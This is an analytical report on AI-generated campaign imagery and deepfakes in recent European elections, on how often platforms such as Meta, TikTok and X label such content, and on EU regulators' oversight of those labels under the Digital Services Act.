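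AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) applies the same method to the municipal elections of March 2026, covering the competing parties' official accounts from 14 January to 14 March. By then, parties were increasingly using AI images, some of them cartoons, in place of ordinary campaign material. Reconquête and Renaissance, President Macron's party, used AI the most, and the Communist Party used it once. Most of the AI content still had no label, even when it contained an invisible watermark such as Google's SynthID.

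Software could have used those watermarks to identify at least some of the images as AI-generated. Platforms labelled every Gemini file in the upload tests of September 2026, but those files still had their metadata and signed credentials. A campaign designer who puts a slogan over an AI picture and exports it as a new file may remove both, leaving only the watermark.

### The Netherlands in 2025 and 2026

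The HEIO Consortium's *Dutch Parliamentary Elections 2025* (2026) contains the most thorough count of AI content in a campaign. The consortium is a group of organisations that monitored the campaign for the Dutch election of 29 October 2025. University of Amsterdam researchers tracked 3,448 accounts, including those of parties, candidates, commentators, influencers and meme pages, and collected over 65,000 posts from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X over six weeks. Detection software estimated how likely each image and video still was to be AI-generated, and research assistants checked every item that scored above 10 per cent.

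Confirmed AI imagery appeared in 845 posts, or 1.3 per cent of the total. Only 32 per cent of these posts had a label or other disclosure. Most of the disclosures were labels in the platform's interface rather than statements by the account in the caption or image. The figures don't show how many of these labels the platforms applied themselves.

The count includes far more than deepfakes. About half of the images were generic pictures, such as landscapes and smiling volunteers, that a party might otherwise buy from a stock library. The other half were meant to persuade, and far-right accounts often used racist imagery.

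Two members of parliament for the Dutch far-right party PVV ran a Facebook page that received 74 million views between June and October, more engagement than any other political page in the Netherlands. Dutch News' *GroenLinks-PvdA reports PVV MPs over Timmermans AI threats* (2025) describes one of the page's AI-generated photographs, which showed Frans Timmermans, the leader of a rival party, in handcuffs. According to the HEIO Consortium, Meta did not act on user reports, and the page disappeared only after newspapers investigated it and Timmermans's party went to the police.

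The same university team then monitored the March 2026 municipal elections in 30 municipalities. The University of Amsterdam's *New CampAIgn Tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026) reports 192 posts with AI visuals in the first ten days. About 90 per cent had no label or disclosure, compared with 68 per cent the previous autumn.

The difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that platforms had got worse at labelling, because the researchers were now following many more local accounts. PVV candidates in Lelystad produced 37 AI items. Even if all 37 were unlabelled, about 88 per cent of the remaining items would still have had no label, so one local branch doesn't explain the figure. Local candidates may know less about labelling rules than national campaign staff, or care less about them.

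### Hungary's election of April 2026

In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's governing party, Fidesz, was the main source of AI videos in its contest with Péter Magyar's opposition party, Tisza. *Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Budapest research institute Political Capital that appeared on 10 April, describes the videos that reached the most people or caused the most debate. It covers prominent cases instead of a sample of posts, so it shows how parties used AI but not how often AI videos were labelled.

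Many of the videos came from NEM (the National Resistance Movement), a pro-government campaign group. All the views below are on Facebook.

| What the video showed | Who posted it | Views |
|---|---|---|
| A cartoon attacking Tisza | NEM | 28 million |
| A "Tisza Santa Claus" bringing a family harmful gifts | NEM | 17 million |
| Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, watching users of Tisza's app | NEM | 10 million |
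| Magyar and a former army chief taking a young man away to be a soldier | NEM | 10 million |
| Ursula von der Leyen telling Magyar where to drive | The Hungarian government | 9.2 million |
| Magyar in a straitjacket | NEM | 7.4 million |
| Von der Leyen phoning Magyar with orders | Orbán and NEM | 5.5 million |
| A girl waiting for her father, who is executed in a war | Fidesz and its Budapest branch | 1.5 million |
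| Zelensky promoting Tisza's app | Orbán | 1.2 million |
| Magyar announcing pension cuts | Balázs Orbán, Fidesz's campaign chief | 500,000 |
| Hungarians abroad saying they will vote for Fidesz (six videos) | Ellenszél, an outlet linked to an opposition party | 141,000 to 330,000 each |
| Magyar smashing a cardboard figure of Orbán | Fidesz's parliamentary group | 239,000 |

Demény and colleagues mention disclosure for only one of these videos. When Orbán posted the video of the phone call from von der Leyen, he wrote in the accompanying text that AI had made it. The video was dark and cinematic and was not made to look realistic, so the notice added little to what viewers could already see.

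The pension video is the clearest deepfake, with Magyar appearing to say things that other people connected with his party had said. The cardboard video is nearly as clear, because someone altered real footage of Magyar's campaign tour to add an act of violence. Hardly anyone would mistake the cartoon or the Santa Claus for a recording, so even perfect labelling of deepfakes would not have covered these two, which account for just under half of the views in the table.

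NEM paid to promote its videos, so their view counts don't show that voters prefer obvious fakes. Six advertisements for the cartoon each reached between 600,000 and a million users. One person can also account for several views. The Santa video had 17 million views, while Hungary has about 8.1 million registered voters, and Meta's advertising records confirm only that the video reached at least 1.9 million different users.

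Meta had banned political advertising, but its filters often failed to recognise these videos as political until they had run for some time. Two pages of unknown origin, "Not Our War" and "Not Our Path", ran 473 advertisements in a single constituency with about 76,000 voters. Four of their war videos had between 182,000 and 210,000 plays each, at least two for every eligible voter. Krekó, Demény and colleagues add in a later article, *Hungary's 2026 Election*, that advertisers relaunched advertisements as soon as Meta removed them. The Commission advises platforms to make advertisers label AI content. If a platform applies that rule only to political advertisements, it is of little use when the platform doesn't recognise an advertisement as political.

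The openly artificial videos clearly reached people, and they could convey their message without deceiving anyone about how they were made. A viewer who knows that von der Leyen never made the phone call may still conclude that Magyar takes orders from Brussels. An AI label contains no information about whether that is true, and experiments on labelled policy messages suggest that it would do little to weaken the belief.

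A court ruled that Fidesz's claims about Tisza's plans were false. Viewers would have learned from an AI label on the pension video that Magyar had not spoken the words, but they would have needed a veracity label to learn that the pension plan did not exist.

Political Capital also commissioned a telephone survey of 1,000 adults in late March. Seventy-three per cent said they had seen political videos on social media that they believed were made or altered with AI. Among those who had, 52 per cent had at times been unsure whether a video was real, and 37 per cent had believed one and later learned that it was fake. The last figure leaves out people who were fooled and never found out. Some Hungarians therefore needed a label, even though 63 per cent were confident that they could spot such videos themselves.

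### Spain after the disclosure duty took effect

By the Spanish general election of 29 November 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act already required deployers to disclose deepfakes. *El PP fa la precampanya del 29-N amb fotomuntatges de Sánchez* (2026), an article on the Catalan site ciberpoder.net, documents four posts on X from official accounts of the Partido Popular, the main opposition party, between 14 and 17 October. The three images and one video showed the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and none had a visible notice that AI had made them. One image, in which Sánchez kisses a former minister in a prison jumpsuit, had 2.8 million views within three days.

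Four posts chosen by a small news site show that the new duty did not stop a major party from posting AI images of its opponent without a notice, but they can't establish how often Spanish parties disclosed AI. The party didn't break X's labelling rules, because X does not require disclosure. The news site also reports that a Spanish bill setting penalties for breaches lapsed when parliament was dissolved.

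The party might reply that these were jokes nobody was meant to believe. That defence works for the video, which shows a former minister as a zombie. It is weaker for the realistic picture of two politicians kissing, because the Commission treats photorealistic satire as a deepfake that still needs a light form of disclosure. However, the picture parodied a well-known photograph of Sánchez kissing his wife, which partly supports the party's defence.

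On 21 October the party posted a more serious video, which used the faces and cloned voices of six people linked to the governing Socialists. Barrionuevo (2026), in *El PP defiende su vídeo 'deepfake' contra el PSOE*, reports that the AI versions made invented confessions and that a party spokesman praised the video's originality. The video had 1.38 million views on X within a week, according to Token Runner's *The Small Print* (2026). The electoral board later dismissed a complaint from the Socialists, according to El Español's *La Junta Electoral desestima la denuncia del PSOE contra el PP* (2026). Defending such a video in the press does not inform its viewers, many of whom will never read the news about it.

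### Why campaign posts lack labels

A missing label can mean that the party did not disclose the AI content, that the platform did not detect it, or that the post was not a deepfake and did not need a label under the Commission's guidelines. The third case may not be a failure, and the first two need different remedies.

The best-documented problem is parties failing to disclose deepfakes. French parties posted unlabelled images in 2024 despite a code of conduct, and the Partido Popular did so in 2026 despite a law. Krekó and colleagues still see promise in voluntary commitments, and cite a code on campaign deepfakes that Italian parties signed. The French experience suggests that such a code needs someone to check compliance during the campaign and name the parties that break it.

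Detection failures are harder to prove, because an outsider has to know that the content carried a signal the platform could detect. The 2026 French posts with intact watermarks are the clearest evidence. The 2024 French images are much weaker evidence, since they may have contained no signal.

Platforms can, however, check party accounts directly instead of relying on signals. Demény and colleagues recommend that they monitor the profiles of the largest political actors during campaigns and make sure that AI content there is labelled. The Dutch researchers showed that this is practical by screening about 1,500 posts a day with commercial software and a team of assistants, which would be a small workload for Meta or TikTok. Such monitoring would cover the accounts that produced most of the content described here, but it would not catch anonymous forgers.

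The French and Dutch researchers counted AI visuals of many kinds, including cartoons and decorative backgrounds that fall outside the deepfake definition. This makes the campaign figures look worse than they are. The figures of 68 and 90 per cent for Dutch posts without labels therefore don't measure how many deepfakes lacked labels.

The Commission's definition of a deepfake includes invented people who could plausibly exist. Even a harmless-looking generated photograph of cheerful volunteers could well be a deepfake if voters would take them for the party's real supporters. The six Hungarian videos of fictional voters abroad are a stronger example, because they presented invented people as evidence of how a real group votes.

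Demény and colleagues avoid the boundary problem by asking parties to label all AI content, however small the altered part and whatever the intention. This rule is easy to follow and check, but it would put labels on many accurate and harmless posts, with the side effects described earlier. After the election, the same researchers distinguished everyday uses of AI from deepfakes meant to mislead voters about an opponent. They still wanted parties to label both, but thought regulators and moderators should concentrate on the deepfakes, which seems a better use of their limited attention.

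### The dispute over AI's effect on election results

More than 60 countries held elections in 2024. Many commentators had predicted large amounts of deceptive AI content, and many later concluded that they had overestimated the danger. The HEIO Consortium cites Wired magazine's count of only 78 confirmed deepfakes across all those elections. The Kofi Annan Foundation also saw no significant and widespread use of generative AI in the elections it studied. The Dutch figure of 1.3 per cent of posts fits this view, and so do the results in Hungary, where Fidesz lost despite its AI videos.

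These counts may be too low. The Kofi Annan Foundation itself warns that nobody can state the true level of use, because even platforms struggle to identify AI content. The Dutch researchers found more than ten times as many items in one country as Wired had found worldwide. This was mainly because they counted every synthetic visual, while Wired counted only deepfakes.

The HEIO Consortium instead argues that AI matters more for producing the same propaganda cheaply and in greater volume than for making a single decisive forgery. The PVV page could publish dozens of images a day and repeat whichever themes did well. On Facebook, AI posts had a median engagement about 23 times that of other posts. On TikTok, posts without AI did better, and on Instagram and X there was no clear difference. The Facebook result may reflect which accounts used AI there more than the effect of AI itself.

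The strongest claims that deepfakes affected votes concern those released just before polling day. In Slovakia in 2023, a fake recording in which the leader of Progressive Slovakia seemed to discuss buying votes appeared two days before the election, during a legal pause in campaigning. Demény and colleagues note that the rival party, Smer, led by 0.5 or 1.5 percentage points in the final polls but won by 4.9. They take the wider margin as evidence of the recording's impact.

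The gap grew by 3.4 to 4.4 points. When two parties each have around 20 per cent in a poll of 1,000 people, the margin of error on the gap between them is nearly 4 points, so polling error alone could explain most or all of the change. Late decisions and differences in turnout could also have contributed. The polls can't show whether the recording won Smer any votes.

Both sides sometimes cite the Irish presidential election of October 2025. Three days before the vote, a deepfake showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. Demény and colleagues report that her support fell from 44 per cent in one poll to 40 per cent in another on the eve of the election. Two polls of 1,000 people can differ by that much by chance, and Connolly won with 63 per cent of first-preference votes.

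Her victory does not prove that the video was harmless, since a candidate with a large lead can lose votes and still win easily. Vijay Rangarajan, who heads the UK's Electoral Commission, said that a similar video in a British election "will move a significant amount of votes" (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*). His prediction is plausible for a close seat and a video released too late to correct, but the Irish result doesn't confirm it.

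The effect of AI videos is also hard to judge in Hungary, where Fidesz used them and lost. Krekó and colleagues think the AI campaign was only partly successful, and suggest several reasons. Voters disliked the method, with 90 per cent calling such videos in politics entirely unacceptable. They had grown tired of government disinformation, and Magyar was a trusted opponent who could answer it. All of this may be true, but Fidesz might have lost by more without the videos.

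It also does not help to compare voters who saw AI videos with those who did not. In the Hungarian survey, 88 per cent of Tisza's supporters said they had seen such videos, against 53 per cent of Fidesz's. It is more likely that Tisza's supporters were younger or more suspicious, and so recognised more of the videos as AI, than that Fidesz's videos drove people to the opposition.

The effect of labels on votes is even harder to establish from campaigns. The Dutch data contain roughly 270 labelled AI posts and 575 unlabelled ones, but comparing how often people shared them would not isolate the label's effect, because accounts that disclose AI probably differ from those that don't in what they post and who follows them. Isolating that effect would require a randomised test by the platform.

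## Platforms' own tests and reports, and the regulators' response

Platforms could run randomised tests of their AI labels more easily than anyone else, because they already test other features on random groups of users and log what those users see, tap and share. But they have mostly published counts and announcements of new designs about their labels.

### Meta's change of wording and its label counts

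In May 2024, Meta began labelling content "Made with AI" if it carried a provenance signal or if the person posting it had disclosed that it was made with AI. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July, after complaints from creators. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes 'Made with AI' Label to 'AI Info' After Widespread Backlash* (2024) quotes Meta's explanation that retouching tools can leave the same industry-standard signals as image generators, so photographs with minor edits had received the label. Meta gave the same reason in a Partnership on AI case study, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*.

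Both accounts describe the reactions of people who post. Meta does not appear to have published a comparison of how viewers understood the two labels. The new wording can apply equally to a lightly retouched photograph and a complete fabrication, so it avoids false accusations but gives viewers less information. Gamage and colleagues tested ten label designs a month later, and the two that best conveyed AI's involvement used the phrase Meta had just dropped.

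Meta has since gone further. Under the rules on its help pages, it puts no visible label on a post if signals in the file indicate that AI modified the content but did not create it. Viewers have to open the options menu to learn that AI was used. This is reasonable for a holiday photograph with a blemish removed, but the same rule could cover the earlier example of a real video of a candidate with an envelope of cash added, unless the person posting it discloses the edit.

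Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) gives unusually detailed figures for 1 to 29 October 2024. The last column below follows from the other two.

| App | Times the "AI info" label appeared | Taps and similar actions | Appearances for each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Over 380 billion | Over 26 million | About 15,000 |
| Instagram | Over 1 trillion | Over 60 million | About 17,000 |
| Threads | Over 150 million | Over 480,000 | About 310 |

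Meta described this as "notable user engagement". Meta counts a view whenever the app displays the label, so a trillion views means the label appeared a trillion times, whether or not anyone read it. Taps understate attention, since people can read the two-word label without tapping it. But viewers have to tap "AI info" to learn what it means for a particular post, and almost nobody on Facebook and Instagram did.

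The figures don't show what share of AI posts were labelled, because Meta did not estimate how many had no label. They also don't show whether people who saw the label believed or shared the post less. Meta has enough users to test this, since comparing two label designs takes only a few thousand survey answers and Instagram displayed its label more than a trillion times in a month. Meta may well have run such tests without publishing the results. Reporting that only 10 per cent of users noticed a label, for example, would be awkward for a company that has to defend its labels to regulators.

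### Meta's label for high-risk posts

Meta has two stronger labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", for realistic content that is especially likely to deceive the public on an important matter. A forged confession by a candidate would be an obvious case. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply these labels, after human review, according to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). Meta set up the Board to review its moderation decisions.

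The case concerned a fake video of the Israeli city of Haifa in ruins, which received more than 700,000 views on Facebook during the June 2025 war. Six users reported it, but Meta's policy teams examined it only after the Board took up the case. They then decided that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant. In an election, the same reasoning would excuse Meta from labelling any deepfake it did not review before polling day.

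The Oversight Board ruled that Meta should have applied the "High Risk AI" label. It also pointed out that the only detailed public description of Meta's three AI labels is in the Board's own decisions. The labels do not make Meta's systems show a post to fewer people, but users who try to reshare it may see a pop-up. Meta could easily count how many people share the post anyway, but according to the Board, Meta says only that the pop-up may reduce a post's reach.

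The Board reported in March 2026 that Meta could apply "AI info" automatically only to still images. By September, Instagram was automatically labelling six of the eight videos in Rijsbosch and colleagues' upload test, so Meta had probably extended its detection to video.

Meta replied to the Board on 8 May, according to *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* by Mansour, the Board's co-chair. Meta refused to write separate rules for AI content, but said it was assessing whether it could use the high-risk labels more often and publish the penalties for failing to disclose. Mansour is wary of this answer because a few earlier recommendations have been under assessment for more than two years. Around the same time, Instagram was testing a voluntary "AI creator" label for whole accounts, according to Hypebeast's *Instagram Is Testing Voluntary "AI Creator" Labels*. Like other labels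 that creators apply themselves, it depends on the honesty of the person posting.

### TikTok, YouTube and X

TikTok worked with David Rand of MIT in 2023 to research terminology before it launched its labels, according to Maginative's *TikTok Introduces Labeling Tool for AI-Generated Content*. Rand also worked on Epstein and colleagues' study of label wording, described earlier. In that study, "AI-generated" was the phrase that best conveyed AI's involvement. TikTok uses that phrase, so there is better public evidence for its wording than for "AI info".

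TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) reports that over 1.3 billion videos had been labelled so far. The company did not say how many AI videos people had uploaded, so the share that was labelled cannot be calculated. TikTok also said it had redesigned its labels over the previous year to show whether they came from a creator, a detection system or a TikTok tool, but it published no results on whether viewers understood the difference.

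In the same announcement, TikTok described a test of an invisible watermark that only TikTok can read. The watermark could help TikTok restore a label when someone downloads a video and uploads it there again, but YouTube and X could not use it to recognise the video.

In July 2026, TikTok added educational material about AI. Tubefilter's *TikTok's AI labels might not be effective* (2026) presents this as a response to disappointing research, done outside the company, on whether labels change engagement. TikTok has not said that its own tests failed.

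Google, which owns YouTube, has come closest to criticising labels. In Partnership on AI's *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, Google recommends prominent labels when the risk of harmful deception is high, but warns that a simple AI-or-not label can sometimes make people worse at judging what to trust. This warning is consistent with the experiments in which labels lowered belief in true claims. It also gives YouTube a principled reason to keep some labels in the description, although a deepfake of a candidate is the sort of content for which Google recommends a prominent label.

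X has disclosed the least, and does not appear to have published any test of its label.

### Risk assessments, audits and Code reports

Under Article 42 of the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must publish their yearly risk assessments, the measures they took and the results of their independent audits, though they can leave out confidential information. If a platform relies on labels to reduce the risk from election deepfakes, these reports should contain its evidence that the labels work. Rijsbosch and colleagues conclude that platforms have so far disclosed only limited information about their labelling and its results. An audit would not necessarily show whether labels work, because an auditor can confirm that a platform has a label and follows its own procedures without asking viewers about it.

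Platforms that sign the voluntary Code of Conduct on Disinformation, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, also report every six months and undergo a yearly audit of whether they keep their commitments. The Code has been part of the Digital Services Act's framework since July 2025 (European Commission, *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, 2026), and signatories can use it as a benchmark for compliance with Article 35.

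Under the Code's reporting template, signatories should put their data in context, for example by giving a kind of coverage figure, the "number of pieces of content labelled out of what volume of content". *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, AI Forensics' own report as a signatory, reproduces the template with this instruction. TikTok's 1.3 billion labels and Meta's 330 million labelled items on Instagram are counts without the total volume of content.

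Platforms' reports on the June 2024 European Parliament elections mostly described what the platforms had done. Meta connected 23 national election authorities to a dedicated reporting channel and removed over 4.4 million advertisements in the EU in six months, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. TikTok set up a "Mission Control Centre" for election problems. These steps may have been useful, but counts of channels and removals don't measure whether voters recognised deepfakes.

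### Meta's report and the Dutch election of 2025

Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for July to December 2025 covers the Dutch election of 29 October and votes in Norway, the Czech Republic and Ireland. Meta describes its elections chapter as an overview of its policies, processes and implementation strategies. The table compares the report's executive summary, which gives the highlights Meta chose, with what the Commission recommends including in a post-election review.

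| What the guidelines ask for | What Meta's executive summary gives |
|---|---|
| Whether the platform met its own targets | No targets |
| Average and spread of response times | None |
| Reach and engagement of content it acted on | None |
| Breaches of election policies and cases of manipulation | Over 11 million advertisements removed across Europe in six months, and one covert network |
| Reach of media literacy campaigns | A list of programmes, without their reach |

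The summary contains nothing specific to the Dutch campaign, and the covert operation it mentions was in Poland and Belarus. Meta may have given the Commission better figures in a confidential review, but Dutch voters and researchers would not know. The only public label rate for the Dutch campaign in this report came from the HEIO Consortium, a group of outside monitors.

Meta highlighted a new AI label for video advertisements that advertisers create or significantly edit with Meta's own AI tools. The label appears either in the three-dot menu or beside the word "Sponsored". Neither position is promising, because users have to open the menu to see the label there, and most of Jost and colleagues' participants never looked at the word "Sponsored".

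Some of the report's national figures are also inconsistent. For Estonia, Meta lists over 2,700 advertisements removed for health misinformation, inauthentic behaviour or interference with voting, but gives the total removed for any reason as "over 700". Germany's figures have the same problem. The national totals add up to the 11 million that Meta gives for Europe, so Meta probably listed them under the wrong countries. If so, the Dutch total of over 640,000 is also unreliable. Meta added information to this part of the report in June 2026 but did not fix the mismatch.

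TikTok's account of an earlier election also differs from an outside group's. In *TikTok's Sixth Disinformation Code Transparency Report* (Greer, 2025), the company's Brussels policy director wrote that TikTok had protected the integrity of its platform during elections in five countries, including Poland. AI Forensics examined TikTok during the Polish presidential election and found that it often failed to add notices to posts with AI-generated imagery or allegations of fraud. TikTok also did not show its election information labels to more than 20 million people in the Polish diaspora.

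After the April 2026 election, Hungary's media authority, NMHH, published its own review based on the EU's elections toolkit. The report covers the authority's own activities. To evaluate AI labels, a regulator would still need data from the platforms about what users saw.

### What the Transparency Database records

When a platform restricts someone's content, the Digital Services Act requires it to send that person an explanation, called a statement of reasons. Platforms also submit these statements to the Commission's public Transparency Database, but the database can't be used to count AI labels.

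TikTok's *Statement of reason details* (2026) records that in May, following its own investigation, the company removed a post for breaking its misinformation rules. The explanation is a general description of those rules, which cover hoaxes and misleading AI-generated content among other things, so a reader can't tell from it whether the post involved AI.

Rijsbosch and colleagues looked at the entries for Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and found no way to filter for decisions to label. Only Instagram and X seem to use the "synthetic media" filter, and only Instagram's data could be broken down usefully. Between January 2025 and September 2026, 9.31 per cent of Instagram's statements concerned content tagged as synthetic media. Instagram had removed or demoted 99.97 per cent of that content.

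In October 2024, Meta counted over 330 million labelled items on Instagram with at least one label view. If Instagram entered labels under this tag, they would far outnumber the removals, even allowing for the different periods and for Meta's count probably being worldwide. The 99.97 per cent therefore describes only the kinds of decision that Instagram reports there. It can't show how many deepfakes Instagram labelled or what share of deepfakes it removed, and it doesn't mean that Instagram removes or demotes nearly all the AI content it finds.

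### What researchers can obtain

Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act entitles qualifying researchers to publicly accessible data from very large platforms. Platforms usually provide it through a research API, which lets software request posts in bulk. These APIs leave out AI labels and, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues, severely restrict the other information supplied with each post.

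TikTok's research API omits some posts altogether. AI Forensics checked 260,000 TikTok URLs, gathered from users' donated data and by scraping, against the API. It found that the API lacked information on prominent content, persistently excluded some creators' accounts, and did not give researchers access to some advertisements. A study of election deepfakes that relied on the API could therefore miss some of the most important posts, and the researchers might not know which ones.

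Scraping recovers some of the data the APIs omit. Rijsbosch and colleagues found the labels in the code of X's and YouTube's pages, but could not reliably tell whether the creator or the platform had applied them. Scrapers also break when a platform changes its pages, which makes it harder to repeat an audit at the next election.

Public posts show which posts had labels, but researchers need the platform's logs to learn how viewers responded. Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act allows researchers vetted by a national regulator to request non-public data for studying systemic risks. They could reasonably use it to request the results of label tests. Such a request would be narrow, since aggregate results need not identify anyone.

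### Proceedings, complaints and the Polish request

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million. Notes from Poland, an English-language news site, describes the decision as the first finding of non-compliance under the Digital Services Act. It concerned X's paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its failure to give researchers access to public data, not AI labels. But the checkmark is a kind of label, and the finding that it misled users suggests that the Commission is willing to judge whether an on-screen symbol communicates what it should.

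Two other proceedings are more closely related to elections. The Commission opened one against Meta in April 2024, partly over deceptive advertising and disinformation, and one against TikTok in December 2024 over the Romanian presidential election. The TikTok case focused on manipulation of the recommender system and on political advertising. In January 2026, the Commission also began investigating X over sexualised images made with its AI system, Grok, though labels would do little for the victims of such images. The Commission does not appear to have issued a decision about deepfake labels in any of the three cases.

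The Commission's latest findings against TikTok are about other things. The July 2026 findings concerned the privacy of children's accounts, according to Euronews' *EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults* (2026). In November, the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's feed can trap users in a loop of content about sadness, loneliness or dieting, according to Rzeczpospolita's *TikTok pod lupą UE. Algorytm może wciągać w „królicze nory”* (2026). TikTok can still contest the November findings.

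The complaint most relevant to AI labels came from Poland. In December 2025, a TikTok account posted AI-generated videos in which young women wearing national symbols urged young Poles to support leaving the EU. Notes from Poland reports that the account had existed since 2023 and had posted unrelated videos in English until it took a Polish name on 13 December. A government spokesman said there was "no doubt" that this was Russian disinformation, and pointed to Russian syntax in some of the scripts. The syntax is some evidence of Russian involvement, but it does not establish who ran the account.

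On 29 December, Poland's deputy digital affairs minister asked the Commission to investigate TikTok, make it report on the scale and reach of the videos, consider interim measures to limit their spread, and coordinate with the Polish regulator (Standerski, 2025, *Request to initiate proceedings concerning the TikTok platform*). He alleged that TikTok lacked both adequate moderation of AI content and "effective transparency measures regarding the origin of such materials".

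That allegation could have led to a ruling on labels. The women were invented but plausible, so the videos would probably count as deepfakes under the Commission's later guidelines. A clear label would also have been useful to viewers, since the videos' appeal depended on the idea that real young Poles held these views. However, Standerski did not say how many of the videos were labelled or how many people had watched them, and the Commission would need both figures to judge TikTok's measures.

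TikTok removed the account after users complained, but that did not settle whether it should have detected and labelled the videos when they first appeared. Almost a year later, the Commission does not appear to have announced any outcome of the request.

The European Board for Digital Services, the group of national coordinators, published its first report on systemic risks with the Commission in 2025. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues' summary of the report, the spread of realistic AI content is already increasing risks to elections, public debate, security, health and fundamental rights. Such reports describe risks that recur across platforms and ways to reduce them, but they don't decide whether a particular company has broken the law.

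No published decision so far appears to have been based on a missing or ineffective deepfake label. Labels are optional under Article 35, so the Commission could fine a platform over them only if it showed that the platform's defences as a whole were inadequate. The platform could respond that it also removed or demoted deepfakes. The Commission can demand internal test results in an investigation, so it is far better placed than outside researchers to find out whether the labels work.
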